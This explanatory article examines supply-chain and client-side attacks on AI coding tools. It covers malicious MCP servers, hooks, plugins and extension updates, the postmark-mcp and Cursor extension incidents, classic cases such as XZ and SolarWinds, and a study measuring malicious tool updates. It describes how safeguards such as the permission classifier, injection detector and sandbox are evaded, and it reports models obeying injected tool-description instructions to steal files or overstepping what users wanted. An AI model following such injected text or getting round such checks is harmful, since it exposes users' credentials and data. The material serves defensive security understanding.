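# Supply-chain and client-side attacks on AI tools, and how they relate to prompt injection

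## What surrounds an AI model, and where do its safeguards act?

An AI tool, such as a chat site, a coding assistant or an agent (a tool in which the model takes actions as well as writing answers), consists of a language model and the software people use to access it. The model only turns text into more text, while ordinary programs display the conversation, fetch web pages, edit files and run commands. An attacker who corrupts one of those programs may not need to interact with the model at all.

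A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they chose to trust, or through a component of that software. A client-side attack targets software on the user's machine or in their browser, rather than the provider's servers. An attack through a poisoned plugin on someone's laptop is both. Prompt injection, the better-known attack on AI tools, acts on the model by getting it to treat text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Researchers disagree about how broadly to use the term, but this narrow sense is enough to start with.

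### From keystroke to effect

Suppose a developer opens a terminal in a project folder, starts Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and asks it to fix a failing test. The developer's typing goes first to the user interface. Anthropic wrote the part that displays the conversation, but other companies wrote the terminal it runs in, or the code editor or browser if the developer uses one of those instead. Editors and browsers also accept extensions, add-ons that change what the program does or shows and are often by unknown authors. A terminal or editor runs with the rights of the developer's account, so it can open any file the developer can, which on many machines includes files of passwords and access keys. A browser limits its extensions to the permissions the user granted them, which can be broad.

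The interface passes the request to the harness, the program that assembles what the model reads, calls the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Anthropic's Claude Code glossary describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The harness also runs under the developer's account. Like nearly all software, it depends on packages by other authors, and these dependencies usually have dependencies of their own.

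The harness now builds the context, which is all the text the model receives for one response. For the date bug, this includes Anthropic's standing instructions, the developer's sentence, a file of project instructions that anyone with write access to the project could have edited, and a list of available skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, and often scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The harness adds file contents and command output as the work goes on. The model therefore receives text by half a dozen authors, some of whom the developer doesn't know, as one sequence.

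The model runs on the provider's servers and cannot access the laptop directly. It sends back text that can contain a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it, for instance "read this test file". Nothing happens on the laptop until the harness acts on the request.

Some tools belong to the harness, such as those for reading files, editing them and running shell commands. Others come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to a model through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The server's author writes a tool description for each tool, which the model reads to learn what the tool does and how to call it. A local MCP server is a separate process that Claude Code starts from a command in a configuration file, and it runs with the user's full access. Almost anyone can publish an MCP server. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo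 and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of community-contributed MCP tools at over 177,000. Anthropic checks servers against listing criteria before adding them to its own directory, but warns that it "does not security-audit or manage any MCP server".

To check its fix, the model requests a test run. The harness starts a shell command, which starts a test runner, which loads the project's code and every package that code depends on. All of it runs with the developer's permissions unless something restricts it, and it can run without the model or the developer having read any of it. The harness adds the output to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model responds without requesting another tool.

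Alongside this loop, the harness can run hooks, which are commands it executes automatically when a set event occurs, such as the start of a session, a tool call or an edit to a file. According to Anthropic's hook reference, a hook's process inherits most of the harness's environment variables, where developers often keep access keys. If a hook prints plain text at the start of a session, Claude Code adds that text to the context, where Claude can act on it. A skill can also include hooks, which stay active for the rest of the session once someone invokes the skill, even after the skill's task is over.

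A plugin bundles skills, hooks and MCP servers into one installable unit, so it has no single place on the path. A user who installs one accepts text for the model, commands for the harness and perhaps a long-running process, all at once.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is a problem for agents because tool output goes back into the model's context. For example, the project's readme file might contain a sentence asking any AI that summarises it to finish with a fact about penguins. When the developer asks for a summary, the model ends it with a fact about penguins. This can happen without anyone breaking into a system, because the model receives the developer's request and the readme's sentence in the same stream of text and treats both as instructions.

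That is indirect injection, because the text came in through material the model was working on. In direct injection, the attacker types to the model, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to forget the shop's rules and answer in rhyme. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) explains indirect injection by ranking the parties to an agent by authority, with the system's developer first, then the operator who deploys it, then the user, and last the environment, which includes web pages, files and tool results. Most agents put tool results back into the context without explicitly marking how far to trust them, so the least trusted party can end up with the authority of the most trusted. Indirect injection matters more for supply-chain attacks, because a tool description or a skill is also text that somebody other than the user wrote.

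### Where each safeguard acts

The earliest safeguard is the trust prompt, which asks the user whether to trust a project folder before the tool works in it. Accepting may allow the folder's settings to take effect. Until the user accepts, Claude Code does not apply some of what the folder supplies, such as rules that would approve certain actions in advance. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, is stricter in at least some respects. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, in an untrusted folder it connects to no MCP servers, loads no environment files from the project and asks before every tool call. Google says the trust dialog also lists the commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and changed settings found in the folder, to help the user decide. The user makes this decision before the model produces any output, and it covers everything in the folder.

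Trained refusal comes next on the path. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to be wary of instructions in unexpected places. This training can work only on text that reaches the model, so it can't stop a hook from stealing a password, even if the model would certainly refuse to steal one itself.

Once the model has produced a tool call, the harness can pause for approval before running it. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves edits and most commands one at a time. People tire of this, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced auto mode as the standard setting for most plans. In this mode, the harness approves simple actions, such as file reads and edits inside the project, and sends most other calls to a second model, a classifier,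 which allows or blocks them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the first model's explanations or the tool results, so injected text in a web page cannot reach it directly.

When Anthropic introduced the mode, it reported tests in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the model had gone further than its user wanted. The last figure is rough because it represents only about nine misses. All three sets consisted of actions that a model had requested, so the tests did not measure protection against malicious code inside a tool.

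An injection detector acts after a tool call, on the result. Anthropic's version scans file contents, web pages, shell output and replies from external tools before they enter the context. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the detector adds a warning but still passes the result along.

Trained refusal, the classifier and the injection detector are model-level safeguards, which act on text that the model reads or writes. A sandbox instead uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses a process can reach. Because these limits hold regardless of what the code is meant to do or who wrote it, a sandbox is the safeguard best suited to code nobody has read. In Claude Code, however, the sandbox is off by default, is unavailable on native Windows and, as Anthropic states, applies only to shell commands. Suppose a package contains hidden code that steals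 passwords. If the test runner loads the package while the sandbox is on, the code runs inside the sandbox and needs approval to contact a new network address. If a local MCP server loads the same package, the code runs outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Users can close that gap by running the whole Claude Code process, including its hooks and MCP servers, inside a wider sandbox, which Anthropic rates as low in setup effort.

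### Code that runs outside the model's view

Malicious code can run at two points on the path where model-level safeguards have nothing to examine. One is before the model's first call. Datadog Security Labs traced the startup of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a project whose files defined a local MCP server. The server's code ran after the user accepted the trust prompt but before they typed a request. *TrustFall*, from the security vendor Adversa AI, reports the same order of events in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. Claude Code asks for separate approval of servers that a project defines, but according to Adversa AI, the project's own settings can grant that approval in advance. At that point there is no request, context or tool call, so even a model with perfect judgement could not stop the code.

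Hooks can also run at this point, and they can run later without the model choosing them. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between producing an event and handling it. The model may cause the event, for instance by asking to edit a file. The harness then looks up the hook and starts its command through a separate path, so the model doesn't choose the command or need to read it.

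The other point is inside a tool, after the model has called it. For example, a model might call an MCP text-tidying tool to clean up a project's readme. The tool returns a tidy readme, but before doing so, its code copies a file of access keys to a stranger's server. The call was reasonable and the result is correct. Asking the user for permission does not help much either because, as Kan and colleagues point out, approving a call authorises the invocation without examining the code behind it.

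Chu gives this a formal shape. Divide an agent into layers, each with its own kind of data, and take a defence that reads data from one layer only. Now take an attack that places its payload entirely in another layer. The defence gets inputs with the same distribution whether or not the attack is under way, and so

P(alarm | attack) = P(alarm | no attack).

If the malicious tidying tool returns the same text as an honest one, an injection detector would flag both equally often. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the results match, which real attacks can fail to meet. A careless attacker might let strange text leak into the tool's result, where a detector could pick it up. Still, an attacker who writes the tool also decides what it returns, so it isn't hard to make the results match.

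### Two distinctions: when the malice arrives, and by which route

The malicious part of a tool may be present when the user installs it or arrive later in an update. People and registries (the public services from which users install packages, extensions, skills or MCP servers) tend to check a tool most closely when it is new. If an update keeps the permission granted to the first version, an attacker can get a harmless version approved and then add the malicious part.

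They also differ in how the harm happens. On the direct route, malicious code does the harm itself, and the model doesn't have to read or follow anything. On the context route, malicious text leads the model to take harmful actions. Kan and colleagues combined the two distinctions into four categories in their November 2026 paper, which also tests malicious updates against seven agent frameworks. The classification below is theirs, with simpler examples.

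| | Direct route | Context route |
|---|---|---|
| **Malice present at installation** | A note-taking plugin copies saved passwords from its first day. | A calendar tool's description asks the model to send every appointment to an outside address. |
| **Malice arrives in an update** | A spelling checker works honestly for six months. Its next version also uploads the files it checks. | A weather tool's harmless description changes in an update, and now asks the model to include a private file with each request. |

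Model-level safeguards may stop attacks in the right-hand column, which fail if the model ignores the text or the classifier blocks the resulting call. Coverage may still be uneven, because the inputs Anthropic lists for its injection detector are tool outputs, which don't include tool descriptions. For attacks in the left-hand column, the defender has to check the code, refuse to install or trust it, or rely on a sandbox that happens to cover the right process. Even a good check at installation can't catch attacks in the bottom row, because there is nothing to find at that time.

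Real attacks won't always fit in one cell. A malicious hook in a plugin could copy a password file and also print text that steers the model for the rest of the session, so the same plugin would use both routes. Many prompt injections don't fit in any cell. An instruction hidden in a web page, for example, arrives neither at installation nor in an update, because nobody installs a web page.

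## How do supply-chain attacks on ordinary software work, and how did they reach AI software?

A developer who installs an AI tool also installs the packages it depends on, usually without knowing their names. Ordinary software had the same problem long before language models, and most attacks on AI tools reuse methods that attackers first tried on ordinary software.

### Inherited trust

A package is a piece of reusable code with a name and a version number. When a programmer asks a package manager (such as npm for JavaScript or pip for Python) for a package by name, it also fetches the packages that one depends on, and the packages those depend on. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual total at dozens or hundreds. In *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), Russ Cox, who led the development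 of the Go programming language, counted 1,581 packages in the kubelet. The kubelet is part of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and Cox calls it a fairly small program.

Many package managers also let a package include a script that runs during installation, for example to compile a component for the user's processor. A stranger's code in a dependency three levels down can therefore run before the developer starts their own program. An attacker can also write the code to run only at a particular moment, such as during a test run.

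Ladisa and colleagues reviewed 183 scientific works, along with incident reports and blog posts, and arranged what they found as a tree of 107 ways to get malicious code into open-source software, linked to 94 real attacks or vulnerabilities. A follow-up, *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023), raised the count to 117. At the top level of the tree, an attacker can publish a new malicious package and advertise it, publish one under a name that people will confuse with a real package, or corrupt a real package. The last option covers changes to the source code, the build (the process that turns source code into a finished product) and the distribution of the result.

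The same researchers surveyed 134 developers. About 90% knew of malicious packages written from scratch, but only 64% knew that attackers could tamper with a build. For every type of attack except malicious new packages, most respondents didn't know whether they had any protection.

### Getting the victim to fetch the wrong package

Publishing a malicious package under a look-alike name takes the least effort, because the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the real project. Ladisa and colleagues list "dajngo", which catches people who mistype the name of the web framework django, and "twilio-npm", which looks as if the company Twilio published it. Attackers also use the names of modules that come with a programming language, such as Python's "subprocess", so that newcomers install a package they don't need.

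Definitions of a supply-chain attack differ on whether look-alike packages count. Cox (2026), in *Open-Source Supply Chain Security*, a lecture at MIT, defines such an attack as "the nefarious alteration of trusted software before delivery". A strict reading would exclude look-alike packages, since they don't alter any trusted software. The broader definition used here includes them because the victim chose to trust the package, even if by mistake.

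Many companies keep internal packages on a private server and refer to them by name. In a dependency confusion attack, an outsider publishes a package with the same name on the public registry, so the attack works even if nobody mistypes anything. The researcher Alex Birsan described this attack in February 2021. Packagist, which operates the main PHP registry, explains in *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* that the attacker gives the public package a higher version number, and the company's package manager treats it as a newer release. Willison (2021) points out that one common pip setting made pip search both the private server and the public registry and install the highest version it found.

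According to Malwarebytes' *Researcher’s audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021), Birsan got into 35 large technology companies this way, including Microsoft, Apple and Tesla, and earned $130,000 in rewards for reporting the problem. He didn't change the companies' internal packages and only had to know their names, so reviewing the code in those packages would not have revealed the attack.

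### Taking over a real package

A package's maintainers are the people who can approve changes and publish new versions, and an attacker who steals a maintainer's account can do the same. On 12 July 2018 someone used a stolen npm account to publish a malicious update to a popular package. The update tried to collect access tokens for other publishers' accounts, which could have been used to publish more malicious updates. npm's *Incident report* (2018) estimated that the attacker could have obtained tokens for about 4,500 accounts, though npm found no evidence that this had happened.

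Attackers can sometimes get permission to publish a package just by asking. In 2018 a stranger offered to help maintain event-stream, a widely used npm package, and its author gave them publishing rights. On 9 September the new maintainer released version 3.3.6, which added a dependency called flatmap-stream. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) reports that flatmap-stream contained encrypted code and tried to decrypt it using the description of whatever project had loaded it. The code ran only with the description of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet app, so most developers who tested event-stream in other projects would have seen nothing wrong.

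When Copay's developers built a release, the code changed the app to steal the private keys of users who held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Copay shipped the altered app in versions 5.0.2 through 5.1.0. npm learned of the attack on 26 November, eleven weeks after the release of event-stream 3.3.6. The people at risk were wallet users, and probably few of them had heard of event-stream, let alone flatmap-stream.

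The attack on XZ Utils took far more patience. XZ Utils is a set of data-compression tools that Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins on 29 October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless improvement, followed later by more. In spring 2022 other accounts, which Cox thinks were probably fakes, began complaining that the project was slow and pressing Collin to hand it over. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited how much they could do. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published their first official release.

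Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, studied 1,020 code changes and 307 mailing-list messages from the project. They found that Tan mostly contributed code in 2022 and took over most of the maintenance in 2023, including translations, automated tests and the build system. Much of this work was useful, but it also gave Tan control of the places where a backdoor (a hidden way in) could later go.

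Tan added the backdoor in two parts in February 2024. Most of it went into the public source repository, disguised as damaged test files of the kind compression software uses. The build script that extracted it was only in the release package that Linux distributions download. Release packages normally contain generated files that the repository lacks, so the extra script did not stand out.

The eventual target was SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers. OpenSSH, the standard implementation, doesn't use XZ itself, but Debian and several other distributions had modified it to work with the service manager systemd, which loaded XZ's library. On those systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with the attacker's private key run commands on a server without logging in.

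Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time. In his public warning of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without. By then, the malicious versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux. Cox guesses that two years of an engineer's time would have cost the attacker less than a million dollars, and the backdoor itself perhaps another million. Cox also doubts that this was the first attack of its kind, because catching the first one by accident within weeks would be remarkable luck.

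### Tampering with the build

In the SolarWinds incident, attackers changed a product while its maker was building it. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), by the US government's audit agency, GAO, dates the break-in to as early as January 2019 and notes that the government attributed it to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The security news site Krebs on Security (2021) reports that an Orion update in October 2019 already contained test code from the intruders, who seem to have been checking whether anyone would notice.

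The security company CrowdStrike helped with the investigation, and its *SUNSPOT* describes the next step. The attackers put a program on a build server that checked every second whether a build of Orion had started. If so, it replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then put the original back after the build finished. Before replacing the file, it checked that the original was the expected version, probably because a mismatch could have broken the build and sent the developers looking for the cause.

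SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out as a normal update in 2020. A digital signature lets a customer confirm who released a program and that nobody has changed it since. SolarWinds' signature was genuine, so the compromised update would have passed that check. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the update, according to GAO. The attackers then exploited a much smaller group, mainly for espionage.

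### Why reading the source code is not enough

Someone who read Orion's source files after a build would have found the originals back in place, and a reader of the XZ repository would have found strange test files but not the script that activated them. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), a co-creator of Unix, explained the general problem, which is that even a complete and honest reading of source code can miss a backdoor in the program built from it.

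The argument concerns compilers, which translate source code into the binary form a computer runs. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each new version has to pass through an older one. Thompson builds the attack in stages:

1. Change the compiler's source so that it recognises the Unix login program and compiles it with an additional secret password. The source of the login program stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will see the trick.
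2. Add a second change, so that the compiler also recognises its own source code and inserts both changes whenever it compiles itself.
3. Compile this version once, install the resulting binary as the official compiler, and delete both changes from the source.

From then on, compiling the clean compiler source produces a compromised compiler, which turns clean login source into a compromised login program. No trace of the attack remains in any source file. Thompson concludes that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and adds that the same trick would work in other programs that handle programs, or in the hardware's built-in code.

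Cox reports that Thompson actually carried out this attack on an early Unix system, probably in 1975, after reading a US Air Force report that had raised the possibility. It took 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Cox thinks attackers rarely need anything so clever today, because offering to help a tired maintainer is easier. The cases above support this view, and even the SolarWinds attack used nothing as sophisticated as a compiler that reinfects itself. Nobody can meet the standard set by Thompson's conclusion, but signing software, recording how it was built and rebuilding it independently can make it harder for a product to differ from its source unnoticed. All of these measures still require trusting somebody.

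### The first arrivals in AI software

A dependency confusion attack hit PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training neural networks, at the end of 2022. PyTorch's developers publish experimental "nightly" builds with the latest changes. These builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which the developers hosted on their own server. Someone published a different package under the same name on PyPI, the public Python registry. The developers report that anyone who used pip to install the nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got this package instead.

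PyTorch says that PyPI took precedence over its own server, whereas Willison says that pip chose the highest version number. Under either explanation, pip's choice did not depend on which server PyTorch had intended it to use.

The false package contained code that collected the machine's environment variables, its SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them to an outside server. The code ran when a program imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed it may have escaped harm. Users of the stable version were not at risk. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder under the new name on PyPI so nobody else could claim it. The package's creator denied any malicious intent and said they had deleted the data (Wiz, 2022). Neither claim is easy to check, and a researcher would not have needed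 people's SSH keys to prove the method worked.

The attack targeted AI software, but it didn't involve a model reading any input. The same package would also have worked against a spreadsheet library.

Model files are a more distinctive risk, because loading one can run commands on the user's machine. A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and people share weights casually, assuming that a file of numbers can't do anything. But for years, people usually saved PyTorch models in pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call other functions, including ones that run commands. A malicious file can therefore take over a machine while the model is still loading, and the model might work perfectly afterwards.

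In response, Hugging Face, which runs the largest public collection of models, introduced the safetensors format in 2022. It stores the numbers and a short description of their layout, with no instructions to run. PyTorch kept pickle but restricted it. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its standard loading function accepts only a limited set of object types unless the user turns the restriction off. Earlier versions offered the same restriction as an option, but in April 2025 PyTorch disclosed a flaw in version 2.5.1 and earlier that let a malicious file run code even with the restriction on. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw.

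These changes make the ordinary case much safer, but old installations remain exposed, as does anyone who turns the restriction off to load an old file. A safe format for the weights also can't protect against other files in the same download. Some models come with their own Python code, and a user who agrees to run it must again trust a stranger's program.

### What an AI tool adds for the attacker

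The false torchtriton package already had broad access to the user's files. AI agents have such access as part of their normal operation. Chu lists web browsers, code interpreters, file systems and payment services among the tools that agents use. A photo viewer that opened a folder of access keys would look suspicious, but a coding agent may have good reason to open the same folder. Users also often give the agent working credentials so that it can finish a task alone. An attacker who corrupts the agent's software may therefore already have access to valuable files and services, and the theft may be harder to distinguish from the agent's normal work.

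Automatic updates also help attackers, as they did with Orion. If an MCP server runs on its author's machines, the author can change what it does at any time without sending users an update. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that MCP implementations did not require signed versions or a record of changes, which makes such a switch hard for users to notice.

AI software also includes a model that acts on text. The event-stream attacker had to write code that fitted one app's build process, but an attacker who controls a tool description can request a file in an ordinary sentence and leave the model to find and send it. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift from executing code to interpreting language. Signatures and fingerprints can verify that a description is the one its author published, but not how a model will interpret it. Malware scanners that look for suspicious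 code may miss a malicious description written in ordinary language.

For the attacker, the drawback is reliability, because the model may not comply. The program inside torchtriton did not have to persuade anyone.

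## How can a trusted plugin or extension turn malicious after it is installed?

An update can inherit the permission a user gave an earlier version, because the approval is tied to the tool's name and not to its code. Kan and colleagues call this the tool update gap and found it in all seven harnesses they examined.

An installed tool can receive new code without anyone approving it. Some MCP servers start from a command that gives only a package name, so the package manager may fetch a newer version the next time the server starts. A harness can also pick up new code when it restarts a local server or reconnects to a remote one. An update can also add a hook. If the tool keeps its name and description, the change isn't visible to the model, and probably not to the user either.

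### One added line in postmark-mcp

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. Its MCP server, available on GitHub, lets AI assistants send email and work with templates. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to Postmark copied that server's code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp.

The security company Koi, which discovered the attack, reports that the first 15 versions of the package worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that BCC'd every outgoing email to an address belonging to the developer, without showing that address to the other recipients. Koi described the package as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

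Suppose a user asks their assistant to email a customer an invoice. The model calls the tool with the customer's address and the text. The tool's code then adds the developer's address, which was not in the call, sends the email and reports success. The model only asked for an ordinary email, although Koi sometimes writes as if the assistant had agreed to copy the emails to the developer. In the terms used earlier, this was an attack by the direct route.

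According to The Hacker News, the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version, 1.0.16, on 17 September, so only clean versions were available for about two days. That is long enough to get past a check that looks only at the first version, but hardly long enough to earn a reputation. The dates therefore don't fit well with Koi's account, which presents the case as a betrayal of long-earned trust in a tool that had become part of developers' daily work. The package's credibility probably came from Postmark's name and from the developer, who used a real name and maintained 31 other packages.

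The short interval also means that many users may have installed the package after the malicious line was added. For them, it was a look-alike package that was malicious from the start. Only users who had installed an earlier version were attacked through an update.

The scale is uncertain too. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were sending the developer 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads. Only the download figures are measurements, and a download isn't necessarily a new user.

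The developer didn't reply when Koi contacted them, but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but copies already installed kept forwarding email until their users removed them.

### The tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, runs an extension marketplace where users can get Anthropic's Claude Code extension. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the marketplace offered a maliciously altered copy of that extension from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time on 29 October 2026. Cursor said no more than 5,000 users were affected.

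*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a news digest, reports that Cursor updates extensions automatically unless the user changes the setting, and that the malicious code ran as soon as the extension loaded. Many people who had installed the genuine extension months earlier may therefore have received the altered one just by leaving their editor open, without clicking on anything or sending Claude a message.

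The code first collected details including the machine's name, its public internet address, the user's name and the email address in their settings for Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code. It also collected the names of environment variables, but not their values, which would have contained any access keys.

Then it tried to give the attacker a way back in through SSH, the remote-login system that the XZ attacker also targeted. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in and tried to turn on the machine's SSH service. It also tried to open a reverse tunnel, a connection that the victim's machine starts and the attacker can use to reach it. Background scripts retried the tunnel about once a minute, and the code tried to make them run again after a restart.

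The login part mostly failed because switching on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which the extension did not have on most Macs and Windows machines. Cursor also mentions errors in the malicious code, and concludes that the attacker could not have logged in to those machines through the tunnel. A developer who had already switched on SSH might not have been protected.

The other steps needed no special rights, so even where the login failed, the extension still added the attacker's key, installed its background scripts and sent off the machine's details. Uninstalling the extension might not stop the scripts, which could keep running on their own. According to the digest, updating to Anthropic's next version, 2.1.314, didn't remove them. Cursor advised affected users to run a clean-up script and replace any credentials accessible from the machine.

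Cursor's first notice named only version 2.1.313. On 30 October, Cursor updated the notice to add version 2.1.312 and specify the Windows and macOS builds. Anyone who checked on the first day and had 2.1.312 installed could have wrongly concluded that they were safe.

The first explanations of the cause also needed correcting. The technology chief of a security company said that the malicious version had come from Anthropic's official account on Cursor's marketplace, and one researcher published a post titled "Anthropic hacked". An Anthropic employee replied that neither the company's systems nor its employees' laptops had been compromised. On 13 November, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* gave a fuller account, which agrees with Anthropic's:

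1. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks, a company that provided it with model training and inference. Fireworks exposed the key.
2. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. A small number of these contained credentials that nobody had removed.
3. Those credentials opened some of the online services Cursor used internally, where the attacker reached old source code, customer-support data and more credentials.
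4. With a stolen credential, the attacker placed altered copies of the extension directly on the cache from which Cursor's marketplace served downloads.

The attacker therefore didn't need Anthropic's account. The marketplace takes its extensions from a public registry called Open VSX, and according to Cursor, the malicious copies were never on it. Cursor also describes the 5,000 more cautiously in this account, as the maximum number of users who could have received the malicious build, so fewer may have run it.

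Part of the chain is specific to AI tools. The record of a coding agent's session can contain passwords and keys from files the agent read. Cursor had stored such records for model training, with permission from users who had not turned on its Privacy Mode, and then shared them with a supplier.

It is less clear how the key got out of Fireworks. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two incidents. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October, and the second began on 23 October at a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. Cursor does not say which incident exposed its key. Cursor says it had noticed the intrusion and begun replacing credentials before the attacker published the extension, so the attacker apparently found a credential that still worked.

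### Measuring what a malicious update can do

The two incidents show that such attacks happen, but not how reliably they work. Kan and colleagues built their own version, ETUDE (Exploiting Tool Updates for Direct Execution), and tested it in seven harnesses: Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose.

In this threat model, the attacker controls the releases of one tool, but not the harness, the model, the user's requests or any other tool. The tool is harmless when the user installs it. A later update keeps the tool's name, description and normal behaviour, but adds a hidden operation to each call. If the hidden operation fails, the tool still returns its usual result.

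In the main test the tool tidied documents written in Markdown, a simple formatting language, by removing stray spaces and repeated blank lines. The user asked the agent to clean one document with it. Meanwhile, the attack had one of three objectives:

- **Theft:** read a separate file of fake credentials and send its full contents to a server.
- **Unwanted action:** place an order through a test service.
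- **Tampering:** overwrite a separate research note with specified text.

The researchers checked for evidence of each attack rather than relying on the model's account of what had happened. They counted a theft only if the receiving server had a matching copy of the file, an order only if it appeared in the service's records, and tampering only if the note contained the complete specified text. They scored the user's task separately by checking whether the final reply contained the whole cleaned document.

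The four conditions were the categories introduced earlier, which are defined by when the malicious part arrives and which route it takes. For the context route, the researchers added an instruction to the tool description for the model to make a second tool call, which would do the harm.

The researchers also added a security scanner that used a language model to review each tool's code before its first use. A tool could run only if the scanner approved it, but the scanner did not check updates. The harnesses have no such review by default. The researchers added it to find out what an attacker gains by starting with a clean version.

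Each condition covered 2,100 planned tasks, 100 for every combination of harness and objective. All tasks used GLM-5.3-Flash. The table gives the share of tasks in which the attack achieved its exact objective.

| | Direct route | Context route |
|---|---|---|
| **Malice present at installation** | 0% | 2.9% |
| **Malice arrives in an update** | 100% | 20.2% |

The 100% figure is rounded from 2,098 successes in 2,100 tasks. Users also received their cleaned document in 99.6% of those tasks, so the output gave them almost no reason for suspicion.

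The top row is low because the scanner blocked nearly every tool, either by rejecting it or by failing to reach a verdict. It stopped every tool with malicious code, and those with malicious descriptions in 95 of 105 test rounds. Without the scanner, malicious code present at installation would presumably have succeeded about as often as the malicious update. Starting with a clean tool therefore helps an attacker only against people who check tools before installing them.

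The 100% figure is the chance of harm per task once a bad update has arrived and the user approves the call, not the chance that a user will receive such an update. The researchers carried out each update themselves, by restarting or reloading the tool in whatever way the harness provided, and approved every call that needed permission. The approvals are at least realistic, since users accept most permission prompts. The researchers also wrote all the tools themselves, and didn't test the attack on real users or inside a popular tool.

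### Why instructions to the model worked less often

On the direct route, the model only has to make the call that the user's request already requires, but on the context route it must also make a second call. The model made no second call in 1,440 of the 2,060 tasks that ran a tool with an updated description, and it completed nearly all of those 1,440 normally.

Whether the model made the extra call also depended on the harness. It did so in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code and in none of 300 in OpenCode, although both harnesses used GLM-5.3-Flash and passed on the new instructions. Kan and colleagues suggest that each harness's own prompts affect whether the model treats the added text as part of normal procedure. Because Claude Code was not running an Anthropic model in this test, the result is not evidence of how Anthropic's models would have responded.

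In one respect, the 20.2% success rate understates the danger, because it counts only the 424 tasks in which the model achieved the exact objective. In another 196 tasks, the model made the extra call but overwrote the research note with the wrong text, which would still have harmed the note's owner. Counting all 620 tasks as successes raises the rate to 29.5%.

The figure is also less precise than one would expect from 2,100 tasks. The researchers ran the tasks in rounds of 20, with five rounds for each combination of harness and objective. In several combinations, one round succeeded completely and the other four failed completely. Tasks in the same round didn't behave like independent trials, so another run might have given a noticeably different average.

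To see whether the choice of model mattered, the researchers repeated the theft test with Qwen-3.8-27B and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the latter with step-by-step reasoning both on and off. Including the original model, they tested 28 combinations of model setting and harness. Malicious code succeeded in 80% to 100% of tasks in every combination, averaging 96.4%. The success rate of malicious instructions ranged from 0% to 100%. With DeepSeek's reasoning on, the instructions failed in all seven harnesses, while the code still succeeded in 93% of tasks.

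When the code failed, it was often because the model had used the tool incorrectly. In a further test with a tool that calculated statistics from a table, the model garbled the table in 33 calls, so the tool stopped before it reached either the statistics or the hidden operation. A more capable model would probably make fewer such mistakes, which would help both the user and the attacker.

GLM-5.3-Flash seems, from its name, to be one of its maker's lighter models. The model's strength matters little on the direct route, where it only has to call a tool correctly. On the context route, a stronger model might resist the added instructions more often or follow them more competently, so the 20.2% may not hold for stronger models.

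The paper's abstract gives different overall figures, 97.6% for the attack and 95.9% for the user's task. They match an average over 42 combinations: the 21 in the main test (seven harnesses and three objectives) and 21 more from the theft test with the other model settings (seven harnesses and three settings). For the attack, the calculation is

(21 × 99.9% + 21 × 95.2%) / 42 ≈ 97.6%.

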